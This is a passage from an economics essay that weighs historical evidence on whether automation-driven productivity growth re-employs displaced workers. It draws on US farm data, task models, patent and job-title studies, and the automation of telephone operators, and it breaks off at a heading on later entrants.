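# Does productivity growth from automation absorb displaced workers? The evidence of the twentieth-century middle class

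## The argument and its terms

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A combine harvester, for example, cuts and threshes wheat, which labourers once did with scythes and flails. Since the eighteenth century, some writers have feared that automation would leave many people without work. A common reply is that it makes a society rich enough to re-employ most of the workers it displaces and to support the others. Proponents of this view often point to the middle class, which grew large in Western Europe and North America in the twentieth century and in much of Asia some decades later.

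The reply draws much of its force from the history of farming. Agriculture employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin. (The later figures count only people with jobs, which makes little difference to a fall this steep.) The number of self-employed and family farmworkers also fell, from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). The mass unemployment of the 1930s did not last. In April 2026, with hardly anyone left in farming, the unemployment rate was 4.3%, which a 2026 article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, cited as a reason for optimism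 about jobs and artificial intelligence. *In Praise of Job Destruction*, a post on the blog Fake Nous, presents the same inference as a puzzle: if one farmer now grows what about a hundred medieval farmers grew, why are 85% of people not unemployed?

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automation raises output per hour of work.
2. The added income creates work for most of the people whom machines displace.
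3. The gains exceed the cost of supporting the rest.
4. Large parts of the population did share in the gains, as the middle classes of the West and Asia show.
5. So the gains from automation have outweighed its costs.

The claims about new work and about support (premises 2 and 3) depend on each other, because the more people fail to find work, the more everyone else has to pay to support them. Some optimists rely almost entirely on new work. The Hoover article, for instance, opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and argues that if governments had used one a century ago to replace farm jobs, taxes would have been higher and many valuable goods and services would never have existed. The claim about the middle class (premise 4) is both historical and causal, since a middle class that grew for other reasons would be poor evidence about automation.

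Several of the words in this debate have a technical meaning or a loose everyday one that causes trouble.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | A rise in output per hour worked | A mill that made 10 metres of cloth per hour of work now makes 12. |
| Total factor productivity | Output per unit of all inputs together | A farm gets more wheat from the same land, labour, fuel and fertiliser. |
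| Displacement | The loss of tasks or jobs by workers because machines now do them | Power looms arrive and forty hand weavers lose their trade. |
| Reallocation | The movement of workers between employers, occupations, industries or places | A weaver leaves for a job on the railway. |
| Reinstatement | The creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines | The mill starts to need mechanics who can repair looms. |
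| Wage bill | Total pay, which is employment times average pay; a measure of the demand for labour | A mill with 100 workers on $30,000 each has a wage bill of $3 million. |
| Labour share | The part of national or industry income that goes to workers | If that mill earns $5 million after paying for materials, its labour share is 60%. |
| Incumbents and later entrants | People who held the job when machines took it over, and people who reached working age afterwards | A weaver of 45 is an incumbent; her daughter of six will be a later entrant. |
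| Middle class | Households within a stated income band, absolute or relative to the median | With a median of $60,000, a band from two-thirds to twice the median runs from $40,000 to $120,000. |
| Transfer | A payment or service that someone receives without working in return, usually out of taxes | A disabled miner draws a state benefit. |
| Support burden | The share of workers' income needed to maintain people who do not work | Nine workers on $1,000 a week give up $100 each to keep a tenth person, a burden of 10%. |
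| Compensation test | The Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain, whether or not they pay | A loom that brings its owner and customers $10 million and costs weavers $6 million passes, even if the weavers get nothing. |

Dimitri and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity grew 1.9% a year in agriculture from 1948 to 1999, against 1.3% in manufacturing. At 1.9% a year, a farm gets about 2.6 times as much from the same inputs after 51 years. Output per hour of farm work can rise faster, because tractors and chemicals also replace labour.

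### Three meanings of absorption

Absorption is the re-employment of displaced labour, and people use the word for three different outcomes. Suppose a coal mine closes and a thousand miners lose their jobs. Ten years later, a hospital and a warehouse in a city two hundred miles away have together hired a thousand people. The total number of jobs has recovered. If the miners' sons and daughters took the new jobs, later entrants have found work. Whether the miners themselves have recovered depends on what they did in those ten years and what they earned.

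Total employment can recover even if none of the displaced workers finds another job. During the Depression, the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, and added that age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) quote him among many earlier writers in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. Measured by total jobs, the process he described would end in full absorption. Mokyr and colleagues distinguish between generations when they discuss Britain's handloom weavers, whose trade the factories wiped out after 1815. The weavers' children could work in the cotton mills, or train as engineers and telegraph operators.

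Loose wording hides the difference. Quartz's summary of the farm story says that "displaced agricultural workers and their descendants" moved into factories and services, then concludes that the economy absorbed "these workers". But the farm share of employment falls by the same amount whether a farmer of 45 finds a factory job or farms until he dies while his daughter becomes a typist. Almost nobody who farmed in 1900 was still working in 2000. The headline figures are therefore good evidence that the total number of jobs kept up and that later entrants found work, but they don't show what happened to the farmers themselves. Premise 2, as usually stated, is about the people whom machines displaced.

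### Hot dogs and buns

*The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses a small example to give the standard explanation of why total employment should recover. An economy has 30 units of labour and makes only hot dogs in buns. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so the economy can make 10 hot dogs in buns. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, each hot dog in a bun takes 2 units, and the same 30 units of labour make 15.

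In general, if a hot dog takes *h* units of labour and a bun takes *b*, then *L* units can make *L*/(*h* + *b*) pairs. Selling *D* pairs keeps *D*(*h* + *b*) units at work. When productivity rises, everyone stays at work only if *D* rises to the new maximum. The later version of the example in Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment* (2017) compares two extremes: 15 pairs with everyone at work, or 10 pairs with a third of the workforce idle. The table adds a case in between.

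| | Before the machine | After, buyers want 15 | After, buyers want 12 | After, buyers want 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour making hot dogs | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Labour making buns | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Idle labour | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The happy outcome requires buyers to want half as many again. The economist Paul Krugman, who published a hot-dog economy of his own in *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), thought this reasonable to expect. If production doubles and all of it sells, income doubles too, and he saw no reason why consumption would not double as well. Shortfalls in total demand do occur, he wrote, but they come from people trying to hold more cash than exists, and a central bank can usually cure them by issuing more. The extra spending can also go to goods other than the one that became cheaper. As farm productivity rose, Americans spent a falling share of their income on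 food and bought other things.

The argument also assumes that workers are interchangeable. Five units of labour move from hot dogs to buns, and the arithmetic works only if a sausage-maker bakes as well as a baker and lives near a bakery. It also assumes that the move takes no time. Arbital concedes that the economy may not reach the better outcome "right away", and a long delay may mean that a 55-year-old sausage-maker never has a second career.

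Krugman's and Yudkowsky's examples also assume that labour is the only input, as Krugman states explicitly. Nobody owns the machine, so no income goes to an owner, and the labour share is 100% before and after. Such examples can illustrate how the number of jobs recovers, but they cannot show whether workers share in the gains, because they assume that workers receive all of them.

Krugman checked his parable against the record, treating manufacturing as the hot dogs and services as the buns. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, American output of each roughly doubled. Employment fell slightly in manufacturing and grew by 90% in services, and the economy added more than 45 million jobs. These figures are solid support for the claim that total employment recovers. Yudkowsky uses the example as a baseline. If people fail to find new work, as seemed to be happening after the 2008 recession, he reasons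 that something must be obstructing them. The possible obstacles he lists include occupational licensing, tight money, and benefits that shrink so fast as earnings rise that a poor family may keep only 30 cents of an extra dollar.

In the bad case on the right of the table, the ten idle units of labour could mean that ten people are out of work or that all thirty work two-thirds of their old hours. Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) similarly notes that 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone involve about the same total hours. The two outcomes differ in how those hours are distributed.

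### The lump of labour fallacy

The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that every job a machine takes leaves one more person idle. The farm record refutes it. Autor (2015) explains in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* why the belief is wrong in general. Machines replace labour in some tasks, but they also make other labour more productive and raise output in ways that increase the demand for workers.

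David Schloss coined the phrase "lump of labour" in 1891 for a belief he found among workers who were paid per item. He wrote that they held back so that the work would spread over more men. Walker points out in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that Schloss expressly separated this idea from the length of the working day and was sympathetic to an eight-hour limit. Later economists nonetheless used the phrase against proposals for shorter hours. Walker complains that they seldom offer evidence that anyone who makes such proposals believes the amount of work is fixed, and in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (2007) he adds that their explanations of the fallacy contradict one another. He favours work-sharing, so he has a stake in this, but his complaint seems fair. It also applies beyond the debate over working hours, because a person can worry about displacement without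 believing that the amount of work is fixed.

The case in which buyers want 12 hot dogs shows this. Making 10 pairs now takes only 20 units of labour, so the machine has displaced 10. Demand then grows to 12 pairs, which takes 24 units. The amount of work was not fixed, but only 4 of the 10 displaced units have found new work, so it is also wrong to claim that most displaced labour does so. Rejecting the fallacy establishes that the amount of work *can* grow, but evidence is needed to determine how much it grows, how soon, at what pay and for whom.

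In 1917 the labour economist Robert Hoxie granted that the economists were right about society as a whole in the long run, but objected that from the workers' point of view "there is no society as a whole". Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory" (the "lump of labor")* (2017) reprints the passage.

### Earlier rounds of the worry

David Ricardo once thought machinery was a general good, but by 1821 he had decided that it was often very harmful to labourers. In 1848, John Stuart Mill doubted that it often hurt labourers as a class, even temporarily. According to Mokyr and colleagues, most economists agreed by the early twentieth century that displacement was real but temporary and that the gains lasted. They also observe that anxiety about displacement has often returned when growth was weak.

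The question returned in 1930 with Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which describes technological unemployment as what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. But he did not expect new jobs to fill the old working week. He thought people would have to share the remaining work, perhaps by working fifteen hours a week, so his essay only partly supports the argument that productivity growth re-employs displaced workers.

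In the United States unemployment crept up after the Korean War, and many people blamed automation. Congress set up a commission to study the matter in August 1964, when the rate was about 5.0%. By the time it reported, in February 1966, the rate was 3.8%, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It reasoned much as in the hot-dog example, with a growing labour force added. Unemployment falls only when

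growth of output > growth of productivity + growth of the labour force − fall in average hours.

Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. The commission held that this slowdown had raised unemployment, and that faster technological change was not needed to explain the rise. Another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented it. When growth picked up to slightly more than 4.5% a year after 1960, unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

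The commission distinguished the general level of unemployment from the displacement of particular workers at particular times and places, and it thought technology was a major factor in that displacement. It thought new entrants' difficulty finding jobs depended mainly on total demand. For people whom growth alone would not help, it recommended public jobs, with the government as employer of last resort, and an income floor for families.

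## How automation can raise or lower the demand for labour

The commission's inequality applies to a whole economy. When a single industry automates, the effect on jobs there depends largely on how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

### Demand within one industry

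Suppose that output per hour in a cotton mill doubles and that competition then halves the price of cloth. The work needed equals the amount of cloth people buy divided by output per hour, so employment changes by a factor of

2^*e* ÷ 2,

where *e* is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as much cloth and employment rises by 41%. At 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much and employment falls by 29%. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves employment where it was. (In Yudkowsky's hot-dog economy, buyers who want 15 pairs have an elasticity of 1, and buyers who want 12 have one of about 0.45.)

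Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used this relation to explain why rising productivity in American manufacturing first came with job growth and later with job losses. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, yet employment grew, because Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from well above 1 to almost zero, though he describes his estimates as very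 rough.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people buy a product first for the uses they value most. He writes in a shorter account that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes, so cheaper cloth met a large need. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, so further price cuts raised sales much less.

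A simple example shows how this turns job growth into job losses. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. In the table, the price starts at $8 a yard and productivity doubles three times while wages stay the same.

| Price per yard | Yards bought (at most 100) | Labour per yard | Labour employed |
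|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| $4 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| $2 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| $1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

The first doubling of productivity raises employment by half, the second returns it to its original level, and the third cuts it by 44%. Bessen proves that several common distributions of value produce the same rise and fall. One of them, the lognormal, closely fits the consumption of all three products, but so would many other curves, because consumption rose so smoothly for a century. The model also leaves out substitutes for cloth and steel. The raw comparison of a thirtyfold rise in productivity with a hundredfold rise in consumption is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model.

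So automation can increase employment in the industry that automates, and can keep doing so for generations. But Bessen's result covers only that industry. Total demand for labour also depends on whether workers or machines produce the other things that people buy with the money they save.

### A model of tasks

In Bessen's model, technology makes each worker more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, instead treat automation as machines taking over tasks from people. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, each of which might be done by people or machines.

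The model arranges all tasks on a scale from *N* − 1 to *N*. People have a greater advantage over machines in tasks higher on the scale. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, *I*, and only people can do the tasks above it. For example, if *N* is 10 and *I* is 9.4, the scale runs from 9 to 10. Machines do the lowest 40% of tasks, and people do the remaining 60%.

Automation raises *I*. If *I* rises to 9.5, people keep only 50% of the tasks. Inventing new tasks that suit people raises *N*. If *N* then rises to 10.1, the oldest tasks drop out, the scale runs from 9.1 to 10.1, and people again do 60% of the tasks.

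Acemoglu and Restrepo write Γ (gamma) for the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. The labour share is then

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (*r* ÷ *w*)^(1 − σ)].

Here *w* is the wage divided by the productivity of labour, and *r* is the rental cost of capital divided by the productivity of capital. σ (sigma) measures how easily production shifts towards cheaper tasks when costs change. If σ is 1, costs drop out of the formula and the labour share equals Γ, or 60% in the example. For American industries Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8. At that value, the labour share still depends much more on who does which tasks than on costs. If *w* and *r* start out equal, a 10% rise in *w* raises the labour share only from 60% to 60.5%, while a fall in Γ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by ten percentage points.

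The wage bill equals the labour share times value added, which is what firms earn after paying for materials. Automation raises value added, which increases the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). It also takes tasks away from people, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the wage bill because they raise both value added and the labour share. They call the rise in the labour share the reinstatement effect.

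In an economy with many industries, the demand for labour also depends on how production is divided among them, which is called the composition effect. If $100 of production moves from an industry with a labour share of 20% to one with a labour share of 60%, the wage bill rises by $40, even though total output stays the same.

### Machines that are barely better than workers

A firm adopts a machine if it does a task even slightly more cheaply than a worker. The worker loses the task however much the firm saves, but the gain in output depends on the size of the saving. The formulas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's appendix imply that, when σ is 1 and the amounts of capital and labour are fixed, automating 1% of all tasks raises output by about ln(*c*) per cent, where *c* is the cost of doing those tasks with workers divided by the cost of doing them with machines. If people did 60% of all tasks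 beforehand, they lose one-sixtieth of their work, and the labour share falls by about 1.67%.

| Worker's cost ÷ machine's cost | Change in output | Change in labour share | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.05% | −1.67% | −1.62% |
| 2 | +0.69% | −1.67% | −0.97% |
| 5.3 | +1.67% | −1.67% | 0 |
| 10 | +2.30% | −1.67% | +0.64% |

In this case, a machine lowers total pay even if it halves the cost of a task. Total pay rises only if the worker costs more than about 5.3 times as much as the machine. This calculation holds capital fixed. In the model, more capital raises the demand for labour, so later investment can make up some of the loss.

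Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about "so-so technologies" than about brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but is generally considered poor, so it probably saved little. By the same reasoning, a machine's effect depends on wages, because replacing workers saves a lot where they are scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing fast, than in the United States. Their research found that industrial robots lowered labour demand in the American industries and places that adopted them. Other studies that Bessen lists found either that robots had no effect on employment or that the firms that bought them grew.

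Bessen objects that the pace of productivity growth cannot determine whether jobs grow or shrink. Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when the industries were adding workers, and in the late twentieth, when they were cutting them. This is a good reason not to predict an industry's employment from its productivity alone. But the table above concerns the saving on each automated task, and the wage bill of a whole economy where everything produced is sold. Both accounts can be right, because an industry may lose jobs when its customers have enough of its product, while the money they save creates work elsewhere. Whether the new work makes up for the lost jobs depends on how much customers save and how much of the new production needs people.

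### Farm machines in the nineteenth century

The mechanisation of American farming shows several of these effects. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Agriculture then made up a third of the economy, so this change alone would have noticeably reduced total demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that two other changes more than offset it. Production and employment moved from farming to industry, which paid a much larger share of its income to workers. The labour share within industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890, which they take as a sign of new tasks. Factories that made farm equipment and cotton cloth were hiring, and clerical work grew later.

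On this reading, farm machinery was only part of the reason demand for labour recovered. It helped move production into industry, but the recovery also happened because industry was creating new work for people at the time. In a country that mechanised its farms without such an industrial sector, workers would still have been displaced, but demand for labour would have recovered much less.

### The American wage bill, 1947–2017

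Acemoglu and Restrepo then measured the same effects after the Second World War, using data on 43 private industries for 1947–1987 and 61 for 1987–2017. They divided the total wage bill by the population so that population growth alone would not raise the figure. The table shows the average change per year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
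| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

(Composition and substitution between tasks make up the small remainder.)

In the forty years to 1987, new tasks almost exactly offset the demand for labour lost to automation, and pay grew in line with output. The wage bill per head grew by 2.5% a year, reaching about 2.7 times its initial level. After 1987, automation displaced labour faster, and new tasks for workers appeared more slowly. In manufacturing, this displacement lowered labour demand by about 1.1% a year, or some 30% over thirty years. The wage bill per head still grew by about half over those thirty years, but hardly at all after 2000.

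Growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise the change in tasks, but in their figures the productivity effect accounts for 0.86 points of the fall, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement accounts for 0.34. They suspect the two are connected, since fewer new tasks would also slow productivity growth. They also suggest that the American tax code encouraged so-so automation by subsidising equipment and taxing employment.

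Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share, because neither is directly observable in these data. Suppose an industry's labour share falls by 5% over five years, when changes in wages and capital costs should have raised it by 0.5%. They attribute the unexplained fall of 5.5% to displacement. If another industry's labour share rises by more than such changes can explain, they attribute the excess to reinstatement. They then weight each industry by its share of the national wage bill and add up the unexplained falls and rises separately.

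Both effects are therefore residuals, so they include anything else that changes the labour share. If a few firms come to dominate an industry and raise their prices, its labour share falls even without new machines, and the method counts that fall as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem, and a similar one when employers gain power over wages. The method also assumes that within any five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks. If it does both, the method captures only the difference, so both effects may be larger than estimated.

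As a check, they compared the residuals for 1987–2017 with direct measures of technology. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs showed more displacement, and industries with more new job titles showed more reinstatement. But each measure on its own explains only 8% to 18% of the variation between industries, so the residuals probably contain much else besides automation and new tasks.

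The "productivity effect" is the growth of GDP per head, which rises when machines improve, but also when people are better educated or when more of them take jobs. The table shows that pay kept pace with output for forty years, but not how much of that output came from automation. We would need to know that to judge whether productivity growth from automation absorbed displaced workers.

### New job titles

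Those figures calculate reinstatement as a residual, so observing new work directly would help. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) identifies new work from the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their work. When the bureau's staff repeatedly find a title that fits nothing on the list, they can propose it to their managers, who add it if they judge it distinct and common enough. "Airplane designer" was added in the 1940s, and "technician, fingernail" in the 2000 edition. The researchers compared each edition with the previous one and excluded mere rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

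They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The estimate is approximate because the bureau does not count the people in each title. If an occupation has a million workers and 30 of its 50 titles are new, the method assigns 600,000 workers to new work. A check against the full records of the 1940 census showed that occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, though the increase was less than proportional.

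A new title may also describe an old activity. The Census Bureau added "sommelier" to its list in 2010, long after waiters had begun recommending wine. Autor and colleagues observe that most new work is a new specialism within an existing activity or a niche that has grown. Orville and Wilbur Wright were an exception, giving their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. Because the bureau rarely deletes titles, the lists cannot show how much old work disappeared.

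Autor and colleagues also examine where new work comes from. They used software to compare the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They class a patent as automation if it resembles the tasks that workers perform. For example, a patent for an automatic mail processing machine resembles what mail handlers do. They class a patent as augmentation, meaning that it makes an occupation's product better or more varied, if it resembles the job titles within that occupation, which describe what the occupation produces. One example is a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which they class as augmentation for beauty workers.

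Occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other, and growing demand can attract both patents and workers. To isolate the effect of each kind, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled many later ones. A breakthrough leads to more patents in its field, and its timing is hard to foresee. The researchers therefore compared occupations that past breakthroughs had exposed to more later patents with occupations exposed to fewer.

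Over a decade, 10% more augmentation patents led to about 2% more new titles and 0.36% more employment in the occupation. The same increase in automation patents had no clear effect on new titles and lowered employment by 0.42%. Total pay rose with augmentation patents and fell with automation patents. Chinese competition after 1990 reduced demand for the occupations it hit and slowed the arrival of new titles in them, while new titles arrived faster in occupations whose services were in greater demand because of population changes.

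This is the best evidence on premise 2 so far, and it makes the premise harder to defend as it stands. New kinds of work come from growing demand and from innovations other than those that replace workers. Automation and new work happened to arrive together for much of the century. Because the study compares occupations within the same industry, it cannot measure whether automation helps indirectly by making goods cheaper and leaving people more to spend. Its estimates show which occupations gained relative to others and do not add up to a national total.

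The balance also seems to have worsened. Augmentation patents had a markedly smaller effect on new job titles in 1980–2018 than in 1940–1980, and the job losses from automation patents grew. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's residuals, though Autor and colleagues warn that their patent measures are too crude for a firm conclusion. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions, with a second group in low-paid services. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, add that new work creates forms of expertise that earn a premium, which may help explain why the labour share held up for so long.

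### Spillovers between industries

*Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), by David Autor and Anna Salomons, examines the indirect effects that a comparison of occupations leaves out. They used four decades of industry data from a range of developed countries. They measured technical progress by the growth in an industry's total factor productivity that was common to many countries, since a national boom or a strike would not affect all of them at once.

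In these data, employment fell in industries where productivity rose, but total employment recovered, mostly because employment grew in other industries. Some of that growth came in industries that buy from the more productive ones. If steel becomes cheaper, for example, firms that make machinery from it can cut their prices, sell more and hire. Productivity growth also raised incomes, and a richer country buys more goods and services overall, which increases employment in the industries that supply them.

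The labour share fell in the industries that became more productive, and gains elsewhere did not make up for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the fall appears after 1980 but not in the decade before. So the number of jobs can recover while workers as a group receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. However, total factor productivity also rises for reasons other than automation, such as better management and larger factories, so this result concerns technical progress in general. The effect of automation alone could be worse.

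### Why losses appear before new jobs

Even if the demand for labour eventually recovers, the losses may show up in the statistics years before the gains. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a working paper from November, that this delay is normal. An established firm already has products, customers and a payroll, so it can cut staff as soon as a machine works. A new business has to develop a product and find buyers before it hires anyone, and its founders' unpaid hours never appear in payroll figures. Both authors work at micro1, an AI company, so they have an interest in concluding that early losses are misleading.

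Historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. Firms that started in the same year together still had about 80% of their initial employment five years later.

Esposito and Zhang accept that these totals cannot identify an effect of technology. New firms have no earlier jobs to lose, so they add jobs in every period, with or without computers. Their more useful test compares 84 industries by their exposure to automation patents. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets.

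| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms that started in 1977 or later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

The estimates are consistent with early losses and later gains, but only the early loss is clearly different from zero. By 1998 the standard error for the new firms is larger than the estimate, so the data are also consistent with no recovery in the exposed industries.

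The timing is no clearer from data on new job titles, because two sets of estimates move in opposite directions. In the data of Autor and colleagues, titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of employment in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000, which looks like a wave of new work some twenty years after the first popular personal computers. Esposito and Zhang also report estimates by the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used different lists and found that the share fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

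Over a longer period, the comparison is more favourable to the optimists. Job titles added between 1990 and 2018 account for about a fifth of the work done in 2018. Esposito and Zhang divide this by the shortfall in occupations that shrank or grew more slowly than total employment. The ratio is 1.09, so new work was slightly larger than the relative losses elsewhere. They present it as an accounting comparison, since imports and changing tastes also shrink occupations.

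Late records can make a temporary loss look worse than it is. Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy in which a technology spreads over seven years and hours of paid work dip by 0.23% before recovering in the seventh year. They then assumed that statistics record new activity one to three years late on average. The recorded dip grew to between 0.6% and 1.0%, and the recorded recovery came as late as year 12. The length of the delay is an assumption, but such a delay should cause payrolls to understate new work in the first few years after a technology arrives. Until enough time has passed, though, nobody can tell from the figures whether a recovery is late or will never come.

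## What happened to displaced workers, later entrants and their children

Payroll totals don't track individuals, so to learn what happened to displaced workers, researchers have to follow the same people for years after their jobs are automated, along with others who were too young to have held those jobs. This is difficult for the early twentieth century, when the US census recorded occupations only once every ten years. Economists have recently done it for telephone operators and farm labourers, and Norwegian records make it possible for milkmaids.

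### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American phone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators, and turnover was so high that about 14% of those born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began to install machines that connected local calls when the caller turned a dial. Each exchange switched over in a few minutes, after which most of its operators were no longer needed.

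In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that cities switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. They dated the switches from company archives and about 26,000 newspaper pages, and focused on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

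Their method for later entrants is an event study, which lines cities up by the number of years since their switch and compares them with cities that had not switched. In its simplest form,

effect = (after − before, in cities that switched) − (after − before, in cities that did not).

If the share of young women working as operators fell from 3% to 1% in the first group and from 3% to 2.5% in the second, the estimated effect would be −1.5 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Larger cities switched earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. After that adjustment, employment, marriage and schooling each moved in parallel across the groups before the switch.

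The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, and it fell at once.

#### The women who had the job

To trace the incumbents, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same woman in two censuses. The usual method matches people by name, birthplace and birth year, which fails when a woman marries and changes her surname, so they used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. A grandchild who knows both of a woman's surnames can attach both census entries to her page. This gave them 16,253 operators linked from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

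That is only about one operator in six, and women whose descendants have built family trees may be unusual. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women the family trees under-represent. They also found that a city's switch to dial did not affect the chance of finding a woman. This is more reassuring, because a bias common to all cities would largely cancel out in comparisons between cities.

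They compared each operator with working women from her own neighbourhood who resembled her in age, race, birthplace, marital status and whether they had children. The table shows how much the switch changed operators' outcomes up to ten years later, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Ages are as of the first census.

| | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
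| Still a telephone operator | −8.1 (1.4) | −5.0 (1.3) | −8.3 (2.0) | −12.0 (2.9) |
| Still working at all | −3.6 (1.3) | −2.8 (2.0) | −3.2 (2.3) | −7.5 (2.8) |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10.1 (2.2) | +6.2 (3.2) | +18.6 (4.4) | +6.1 (3.9) |

These figures look modest because many operators would have left within ten years anyway. Only 41% of the women in the sample, including both operators and neighbours, were still working at the second census. Among operators over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, the fall in employment is more than half as large as the fall in operator jobs. Other work had probably not replaced most of the jobs this group lost, although the margins of error are wide. Few former operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards.

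The measure of pay is crude. The census first asked about income in 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median pay of women in it that year. By this measure, former operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of operators in cities without a switch. The measure misses pay cuts within an occupation, and two censuses ten years apart cannot show how long a woman was unemployed in between.

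A survey by the US Women's Bureau, published in 1933, covered 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had re-employed 18 and other employers had hired 33. The other 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

#### The women who came after

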